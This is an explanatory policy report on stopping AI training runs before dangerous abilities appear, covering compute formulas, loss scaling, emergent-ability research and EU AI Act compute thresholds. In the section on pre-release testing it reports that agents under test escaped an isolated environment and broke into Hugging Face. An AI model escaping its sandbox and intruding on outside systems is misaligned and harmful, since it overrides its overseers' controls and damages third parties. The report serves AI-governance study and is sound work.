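# Stopping AI training before dangerous general competence: compute thresholds and capability tests during training

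## What it means to gate training, and the argument for doing it

A gate on AI training is a rule that a training run may not continue past a set point until its developer meets a set condition. Proposed gates are meant for general-purpose models, especially the large language models behind products like ChatGPT, which gain much of their ability during one long computation over a very large body of text. Companies already test these models before release, but a gate would apply earlier, during training.

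The idea of gating training is several years old. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that a developer should delay a planned training run or pause a current one if test results were worrying, and that an outside auditor or regulator might eventually have to approve risky runs. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) noted that he named neither a first limit nor a starting date. No company is yet bound by any such limit.

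### The stages of a training run

Training a large language model begins with pretraining. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the training software feeds it text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. John Schulman, who then led post-training at OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that the resulting model can generate all kinds of web content and take on many different personas.

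Post-training is all the training after pretraining. For a chatbot, it narrows the model's range of behavior to that of one helpful assistant. It also adds ability. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a paper on a family of models from the technology company Meta, describes this stage in unusual detail. Meta's pretrained model had wide knowledge but did not yet follow instructions. Meta taught it to do so through several rounds of post-training on example answers and on human preferences between answers. In the same stage, Meta trained it to use software tools, improved its coding and reasoning, and added safety measures. Other developers rely more heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks.

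Training a frontier model can take several months, and companies commonly save copies of the model partway through, called checkpoints, to check its progress. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests that regulators might require tests on these checkpoints, so that dangerous abilities do not grow or spread unnoticed. Engineers also save checkpoints because machines break. By Meta's count, faulty processors alone interrupted its largest run 148 times, and each time the engineers could resume from the last checkpoint. Stopping and restarting a run is therefore routine, but a stopped run leaves a working copy of the model on disk.

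Before a model is released, staff test it, write code with it and let it act as an agent that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. Models at this stage can be well ahead of anything on sale. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published figures include an internal model more advanced than GPT-6.2. Models can also do damage at this stage. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to an investigation by the evaluation group METR that Exame reported in *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). A rule that applied only to release would not have prevented this, because the harm came from a test.

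A company can release a model through a website or programming interface, and can later withdraw that access. It can also publish the model's parameters, as Meta did with both the pretrained and post-trained versions of its largest model, but nobody can recall them afterward. This is one argument for acting before release. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, adds two more, which are that thieves may steal a model during development and that a company may use it internally without approval.

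### FLOP and the size of a run

The usual measure of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a machine's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with an Nvidia A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

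A simple formula estimates the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, bringing the total to 6N per token.

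Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters and saw about 15.6 trillion tokens in pretraining:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure. The formula works as well for OpenAI's older GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23.

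For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, N in the formula counts only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion, 17 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, some thirty times too much, and would rank the model above Llama 3.1 405B.

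A regulator or safety team can also use compute to estimate how much time it has. Meta ran up to 16,384 processors, each achieving about 400 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 67 days without interruptions.

### Loss, and why generality makes the problem hard

Pretraining loss measures how poorly a pretrained model predicts held-out text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. The loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

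Loss falls with scale in a regular way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form as L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is compute, L∞ is a floor that the loss cannot go below however much compute is used, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to data. The exponent α is small. Kaplan's group fitted its curve without a floor and found an α of about 0.05 when compute was used efficiently, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by only about 11 percent.

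Those modest reductions in loss reflect gains in many kinds of knowledge. A model that gets better at predicting the next token of physics papers, legal contracts and computer programs has learned some physics, law and programming. Developers don't write separate components for chemistry or for finding software flaws. The abstract of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) calls it paradoxical that developers can predict the loss over a broad body of text but not the specific abilities that arrive with it. Shevlane's group concluded that a company could therefore produce a model skilled in deception, cyberattack or weapons design without seeking those skills.

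A developer cannot simply leave out the dangerous abilities, because it chooses a model's training data, and abilities do not correspond neatly to parts of that data. Meta's final mix was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual text. A developer could remove documents about weapons from such a mix, but removing the ability to attack computers is harder, because a model that can find and repair a security flaw has most of what it needs to exploit one.

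*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes an experiment in which Meta added the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks at the end of pretraining. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 24.0 and 6.4 percent, but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta took this to mean that the large model did not need specific examples from a domain to do well in it. The evidence is limited because the main training data already included plenty of mathematics. But if Meta's interpretation is right, withholding examples of one skill becomes less effective at preventing that skill as models grow. A developer can more reliably control how far training as a whole proceeds, which is what a gate limits.

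### Gates, screens and triggers

Much of the existing regulation that mentions training compute uses it for screening, which is milder than gating. A screen is a threshold that triggers only duties such as notification or testing and lets the run continue. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, the provider of a model above a compute threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and manage its risks. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an "initial filter" of this kind. They argue that a crude measure should have light and provisional consequences, and that anything more drastic should depend on closer study of the model. A gate needs better evidence than a screen because stopping a harmless model halts a run worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while screening one costs its developer only some tests and paperwork.

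A screen and a gate can work together. The scheme in *Certified Safe* borrows from the way the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft types. It uses a compute threshold as a screen, so any model due to use more than some large amount of compute enters a certification process. The gate is a Training Authorization, which the developer must obtain from the regulator before the run begins, based on a timeline, estimates of how capabilities will progress and agreed security measures.

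Either kind of rule needs a trigger, a quantity whose value brings the rule into force. Training compute is an input trigger. A developer can calculate it in advance from the planned parameters and tokens, and a company that rents out the processors can verify it without seeing the model's design or data. Loss is an intermediate trigger. It can be measured throughout pretraining but not before, and it doesn't reflect what post-training adds, which thezvi counts as "at least half the picture". Capability is an outcome trigger, defined by what the model can do, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack unaided. It is the closest of the three to the harm but the hardest to measure, because someone has to build the model first and then design tests that draw out its best performance.

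Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with danger, but each only loosely. Meta's engineers used the first two relationships to forecast their largest model's score on ARC Challenge, a reasoning benchmark. They trained small models with up to 10^22 FLOP and related compute to the probability those models gave to the right answers. They then related that probability to the share of questions answered correctly, using the older Llama 2 models as well. They extrapolated to a run several thousand times larger, and the forecast was only slightly too low. The method relied on a test and a record of scores, and neither exists for an ability that nobody has thought to look for.

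One could also set a limit directly on risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider this ideal in principle, but they think current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds and to use risk estimates to help set them.

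### The argument in four premises

Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, summarized the motive for limits. A number falls as models get better. Clever ideas make it fall, and better models are better at having clever ideas. Barak considers it unwise to race around that loop until models outgrow people's ability to monitor and control them. That explains why someone would want a gate, but four further things have to be true for a gate to work.

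1. Dangerous broad competence arrives at a point that people can foresee or can see approaching. A developer might forecast the point from smaller models, or might notice partial abilities building up towards it. If neither is possible, nobody knows where to put the gate. A limit chosen blind may lie beyond the danger, or so far short of it that companies forgo useful and harmless models. A very early limit could still be safe, but its defenders would have to justify the cost with no evidence that danger was near.

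2. Some quantity that developers can measure before or during the run tracks that competence. If the two come apart, a model can stay under the limit and be dangerous all the same. This need not happen by accident. A company under a compute limit has every reason to look for methods that get more out of each operation, and a company under a loss limit has reason to shift its effort into post-training.

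3. Developers measure the quantity often enough, and accurately enough, to leave a safety margin, the distance between the point at which a test raises the alarm and the point at which the model would be dangerous. Call the margin m. Suppose the run advances by v each day, tests take place every T days, results take r days to arrive, and a test understates the model by u. If training continues during testing, the margin is sufficient only when m > u + v × (T + r). With tests every two weeks and a week's wait for results, a 67-day run like Meta's could get through almost a third of its compute before anyone learned that it had crossed the line. Should the margin be smaller than that, the alarm comes after the danger.

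4. Someone able to stop the run does so, and the stop achieves its purpose. If nobody acts, the measurements are only a record of what went wrong. Shevlane's group saw the pressure coming and advised developers to line up other work for idle processors and to avoid promising customers a particular model by a particular date. A stop can also happen and accomplish little. The last checkpoint survives it, and staff can go on post-training or using that copy; a rival's run carries on regardless. And the time has to go into something, such as finding out why the dangerous ability appeared, changing the training method or settling for a smaller model. Otherwise the developer restarts the same run some weeks later and meets the same danger.

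## Whether broad competence appears at a point that can be foreseen

Researchers call an ability emergent when larger or longer-trained models have it and smaller ones lack it. People who use the word may be claiming that the ability arrives suddenly, that nobody can predict the scale at which it will arrive, or that nobody designed it.

A gate can work even if a dangerous ability appears suddenly, as long as it appears at a predictable point. If every model trained in a certain way learned to write working exploits at 10^26 FLOP, and none could do it at 9 × 10^25, a regulator could set the limit at 5 × 10^25. The same is true of abilities that nobody designed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. This applies to answering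 questions in Persian as much as to attacking computers, and an undesigned ability that always appeared at the same point would be easy to gate.

The case for a gate is weaker when an ability can't be predicted, and weakest when it also appears suddenly, because tests then find no partial ability beforehand as a warning sign.

### The evidence for jumps

Much of the debate goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Jason Wei and colleagues collected results from several families of models and plotted them against training compute. On many tasks the scores stayed near random guessing across a wide range of sizes and then rose well above it. The scale at which this happened varied enormously:

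| Ability | Training compute (FLOP) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, with written working | 8.9 × 10^19 | LaMDA, 40 million parameters |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10^22 | GPT-3, 13 billion |
| Math word problems, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.3 × 10^23 | LaMDA, 68 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3, 175 billion |
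| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 2.5 × 10^24 | PaLM, 540 billion |

The word-sense test Word in Context shows how hard it can be to foresee a new ability. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given a single example. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or its training objective, and suggested an architecture that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM with about eight times the compute of GPT-3, keeping the usual one-directional architecture, and it beat chance. GPT-3's developers had misjudged what was missing, even with the failed results available to them.

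One weakness of these charts is that the models on them are far apart in training compute. The next smaller PaLM used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the ability may have grown steadily over an eightfold range that nobody sampled. The compute at which an ability appears also differs between model families. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and LaMDA only at 10^23. Wei's group also found 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, possibly because PaLM had better data. A compute limit based on LaMDA's results would have been too high to stop PaLM's training before it could do these tasks.

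### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their model starts from a loss per token that falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

loss = (N / c)^α, with α negative

The probability of getting one token right is p = exp(−loss), which also changes smoothly. But if an answer has k tokens and the scorer gives credit only when all of them are right, the expected score is roughly p^k. This formula treats errors on different tokens as independent. The paper acknowledges that they are not, but the formula still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

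The same arithmetic applies to any task with several steps. For a task of 20 steps it gives:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

When a model's accuracy per step on a 20-step task rises from 0.8 to 0.95, it gets three more steps right on average, but it completes the whole task about thirty times as often. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.70 would most likely score zero on 100 such tasks, and an evaluator might conclude that it lacked the ability, even though it would succeed about eight times in 10,000 tasks.

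Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. They asked four GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they accepted only exact answers, accuracy on the four-digit sums jumped as the models got larger. When they counted the wrong digits in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the right option in a multiple-choice question gets the highest probability. The team also produced a jump deliberately. They trained image-reconstruction networks whose error fell smoothly with size, but when they counted only images with an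 error below a chosen cutoff, the "ability" to reconstruct images appeared suddenly.

In an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The paper itself was more careful and explicitly did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Finding a smooth measure afterward is also easier than forecasting beforehand. Wei's group had already noticed that models assigned steadily more probability to the right answers while their scores were still at chance, but the group could not work out from this when the scores would start to rise.

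### Harm that needs every step

Partial credit is a fair way to study how models learn, but it can be the wrong way to measure danger. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 independent steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. If a model's success rate on each step rises gradually from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the attack rises from about one in 87 to more than one in three. All-or-nothing scoring produces this jump, but it is the relevant measure here because an attacker who completes only 19 steps has not broken in.

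Retries make dangerous competence harder to foresee. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 80 percent of the time completes the task only 1.2 percent of the time, but an attacker who can make 100 separate attempts has about a 69 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the model can detect a failed step and retry it once, its accuracy per step rises to 96 percent and its chance of completing the task rises to 44 percent, without any further training. The gain would usually be smaller in practice because real failures are less independent than this. Even so, a software tool that lets a model check its own work could increase its dangerous capabilities as much as a good deal of extra training would.

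An evaluator can also use the calculation to foresee such a jump by measuring accuracy on individual steps and working out the chance of completing the whole task. To keep that chance below 5 percent, a regulator would have to stop training before per-step accuracy reached about 0.86. The evaluator must know what the steps are and have a test for each, so the method would miss an attack by a route that nobody had thought of.

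### Plotting abilities against loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, asked whether abilities become more orderly when plotted against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, using 12 sets of questions.

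Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. On eight of the 12 tests, which covered general knowledge, reading and common sense, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects; a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval; and school math problems in English and Chinese. These tests differ in language, subject and answer format, so of all the results discussed here, this comes closest to broad competence appearing at a single point.

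The turning point also appeared under other scoring methods. Du and colleagues found that the probability models gave to the right option, which can vary continuously, also began to rise at a loss of about 2.2. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. Lower is better, and a model that guesses by giving each of four options 25 percent scores 0.75. The Brier score fell somewhat before the loss reached 2.2, but it was still no better than 0.75, so the models had only become less confident in wrong guesses. This result counts against the view that scoring explains every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, mentions further evidence of emergence under continuous measures.

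Loss is attractive as the basis for a gate because developers can forecast it. If they know the loss at which an ability begins, which Du's group calls η, they can use a scaling law to estimate the model size or compute at which a run will reach it. But η is hard to find in advance. The group found a value of 2.2 by training models past it, and the flat scores at higher losses gave no sign of where improvement would begin. The group's definition of an emergent ability implies this, because such an ability cannot be extrapolated from models with higher loss. The method therefore helps the leading company less than its followers, since the leader's model is the first to reach η.

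Small errors in the threshold loss η also lead to large errors in compute. With the exponent of about 0.05 that Kaplan's group found, a 5 percent error in η changes the estimate of the compute needed to reach it by a factor of almost three. The figure of 2.2 applies only to one body of text and one tokenizer, because losses measured on different ones are not directly comparable. These limits matter for the proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, which also pairs levels of loss with abilities.

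### Forecasts made before the result

A stricter test of foresight is to record the forecast before the result is known. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such attempts. In one, shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on company code that was not in the training data. It fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used no partial results from the run itself. The prediction was very accurate.

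The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python programs. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of the compute and fitted this relationship, where C is compute and α and k are positive constants:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Taking logarithms deals with part of the scoring problem by turning the multiplied chances of success on each step into a sum. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reported that its predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. To estimate a pass rate, OpenAI needed every smaller model to solve each problem at least once in many attempts. This restriction matters for a gate because the method could forecast the growth of an ability that small models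 already had in a weak form, but not the arrival of one they lacked.

OpenAI also reported a reversed trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than by how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at it as they grew, but GPT-4 did well. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still. If the task had measured a dangerous ability, that forecast would have been falsely reassuring.

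Outside a single company's carefully prepared runs, the evidence that task scores can be predicted is mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple curve as the loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, scattered too much to show a pattern, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

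The details of measurement also mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the researchers compared models trained on two collections of text. Which collection looked better depended on whether they measured loss on web pages or on computer code. CommonsenseQA gave an irregular curve in one research group's experiments and a clean one in another's. The two groups' experiments differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

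Some apparent failures of forecasting come from weak data, so it would be wrong to conclude that 61 percent of abilities cannot be forecast. In one study, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend only because the study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better methods may help. A company that controls its own data and trains a series of small models for forecasting can do better, as Meta did with its forecast for ARC Challenge. But it has to check each task separately, which requires results from models that already show the ability.

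Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict because they also depend on the probability that models assign to the wrong options, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model may come to assign more probability to the right answer and still get the question wrong because it now assigns even more to a wrong one. A forecaster therefore has to predict how both probabilities will change.

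Even loss takes work to forecast. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on one of 268 million. The result depended most on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers choose before training. They could not estimate a usable law from 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size. They got a rough one from 64, but needed 256 for an accurate one. Small errors still compounded when they extrapolated. OpenAI had an advantage here because it had built its training methods to behave the same way at every model size.

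*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) surveys other forecasting methods, including predicting one kind of loss from another at up to about twenty times the compute, and fine-tuning small models so that an ability appears earlier. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper range of what models with similar pretraining compute achieve, instead of a typical score, because post-training can make their performance very different. A safety limit should depend on that upper range, because one unusually capable model is enough to cause harm.

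### Abrupt changes within a single run

Most of these studies compare finished models, but a gate has to work while a single model is being trained. The best-studied abrupt change within a training run is the formation of induction heads. These are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. They let a model continue a pattern it has seen only once.

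Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied Pythia, a group of open models with published checkpoints. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the models were hardly better at predicting a random sequence the second time it appeared than the first. By the next checkpoint Howe examined, at about 2.1 billion tokens, they predicted the repeated sequence very well. The change fell between these two checkpoints in all five series, although the models ranged from 70 to 410 million parameters. A simpler component, which attends to the token just before the current one, had already formed by the earlier checkpoint. Howe found that this component also formed before the ability appeared in two generations of OLMo, a different family of open models.

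Howe tested whether that component could serve as an alarm by training 30 small models with identical settings and different random starting values. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off a median of 975 steps earlier and ranked the runs almost perfectly by when the ability would appear. A rule based on training loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it mostly detected a change already under way. The alarm never went off in 15 runs that Howe had set up so that induction could not develop.

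Howe then tried to make the alarm fail. In an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful in itself, the component formed in all ten runs where induction was impossible, giving ten false alarms. Combining the alarm with an early behavioral sign eliminated these false alarms. Halving the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of data the model processes between adjustments) more than doubled the delay between the alarm and the ability. The alarm's relative timing was steadier. Across 80 runs, it typically came 84 percent of the way to the point where the ability appeared.

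The work is a single-author preprint, and most of its evidence comes from tiny models and one well-understood ability. If the ratio did hold for a run like Meta's 67-day one, the warning for an ability that would appear on day 40 would come around day 34. Tests run every two weeks, with a week's wait for results, could easily miss that six-day window.

Other abilities may appear at less predictable times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that differed only in their random starting values. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random times, when a model happened to learn which parts of the text to attend to for the task. The paper builds on a finding by Zhao and colleagues that, on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail entirely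 depending on their starting values, and that larger models are more likely to succeed.

Small pilot runs are less reassuring when runs at the same scale can differ in whether they acquire an ability. If a tenth of runs at some scale acquire a dangerous ability, a developer who trains five pilots has a 59 percent chance of seeing it in none of them. Averaging many runs would give a smooth curve and a better estimate of the odds, but a company can afford to train its largest model only once, and that model will either have the ability or not.

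The way models are measured does not fully explain these changes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several continuous properties of small models' output, including word length and vocabulary, and found that they shifted abruptly at the same time. These models are again very small, and a jump in vocabulary is quite different from a jump in the ability to do harm. Still, the result is evidence that training itself sometimes reorganizes a model quickly.

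### Abilities that nobody has named

Every successful forecast above predicted something researchers had already defined. OpenAI could predict loss from runs ten thousand times smaller because loss can be measured for every model, however weak. Forecasts for specific benchmarks worked when smaller models already had some success and the developer kept its methods constant. Otherwise, they often failed. Such forecasts cannot cover an ability that has no test, and Wei's group thought people probably do not know everything a model can be prompted to do.

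Training loss offers one indirect way to anticipate abilities that nobody has named. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, including ones nobody could have listed beforehand. If this holds, a new model trained on familiar data to a familiar loss should bring few surprises before post-training. The prediction does not extend below the lowest loss anyone has studied, and changing the data weakens it even above that loss.

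A developer therefore cannot set a stopping point just short of an unknown danger, but it can limit how far each new model goes beyond the last closely examined one. By the scaling law of Kaplan's group, reducing loss by 2 percent takes about one and a half times the compute. Such steps would be much smaller than the eightfold gap in which PaLM acquired its word-sense ability. A jump could still occur within a step, but the unexamined range between models would be smaller.

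## Compute thresholds in law, and what crossing one triggers

A rule that limits how far each new model goes beyond the last needs a number that a developer can state before training and an outsider can check. Legislators in the European Union and several American jurisdictions have chosen training compute. They set different thresholds and count compute differently, but crossing a threshold mostly triggers requirements for notification, testing, security and publication, so these laws are screens in the sense used in this report.

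### Why lawmakers chose compute

Much of the case for compute is that a developer can calculate it easily before a run and the company renting out the processors can check it. Heim and Koessler argue that a first filter has to be easy to measure early. For now, that rules out risk estimates and capability tests. It also rules out the number of users, which would help show how far harm could spread but is unknown until release.

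Training cost also rises with compute, and few organizations can pay for the largest runs, so a high threshold spares small companies and university laboratories. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, counts this among the main advantages. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold is hard to evade. With a given architecture and training method, a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model, so staying under the threshold also lowers the risk.

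That last argument holds only if the training method stays the same. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress, not evasion, but either way a model can gain the ability without reaching a fixed compute threshold.

Heim and Koessler say regulators should use a compute threshold to identify models that might cause large-scale harm and to make companies spend enough on understanding them. They would also let compute alone trigger precautionary measures, provided the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. Briefly pausing a training run to test a checkpoint might meet that condition, although the duties they discuss most are notification and evaluation.

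Nobody knows exactly where to set a compute threshold, and Heim and Koessler do not think it is obvious whether it should rise or fall over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Evidence that models of a certain size are harmless is a reason to raise it, and so are falling compute prices, which let smaller companies train models that cross it.

### The European Union's 10^25 threshold

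The European rules use two compute thresholds, the lower of which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions both for models that meet this test and for models that don't. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the test, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose because it does only one job. Companies that sell general-purpose models are mainly required to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

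The higher threshold triggers the safety duties. According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission does not read this as a fixed level, so the standard rises as the leading models improve. That works for a law meant to monitor the most advanced models, but it would not work for a rule meant to stop training before a model becomes dangerous. A model that can carry out a serious cyberattack today will still be able to do so in two years, when it may no longer rank among the most advanced.

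According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In practice, this should happen around the start of training. Companies plan and reserve compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run and send the notice if the estimate is above 10^25. If the estimate is lower, they must keep counting compute during the run and afterward. The notice must give the compute figure to two significant digits and explain how the company calculated it. Article 52 contains no waiting period, so a company can send the notice and start training the same day.

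A company may argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The company carries the burden of proof, and the European Commission asks it for actual benchmark results or forecasts based on smaller models. It cannot rely on planned safeguards to avoid the systemic-risk classification, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

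Four duties follow from the classification. Under Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, the company must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that stem from the model's development
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

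A voluntary code of practice says more about when companies should test.

The Commission can also place a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used and the kinds of input and output the model handles. This lets the Commission catch an unusually efficient model, but only once it knows the model exists.

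The threshold has not changed since the Act became law. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and national governments had urged one and tens of models looked likely to cross the threshold within months. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, but did not change the compute threshold. In late November 2026, the Commission's website still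 gave the threshold as 10^25.

### Which operations count

A threshold is only as clear as the method of counting. The Commission's general rule is to include all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its guidelines apply the rule as follows:

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including data the developer throws away | Yes |
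| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model from which this one learns by distillation | No |
| Training the separate models that score answers during RL | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that contribute only through what staff learn from them | No |

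If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The same logic seems to cover the attempts a model makes during RL, most of which may fail.

The exclusion for parent models leaves a gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens of private training text and then trains a model with 30 billion parameters on them. Writing a token takes about 2N operations, because there is no backward pass:

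Writing the text: 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^12 ≈ 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Training the small model: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The compute that counts toward the small model's total is about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, although much of the model's ability comes from a parent model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still classify the small model by decision, but it would not learn of the model through the compute count.

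Companies may estimate compute by any method they believe accurate to within 30 percent. One method is the 6 × N × D formula. The other starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

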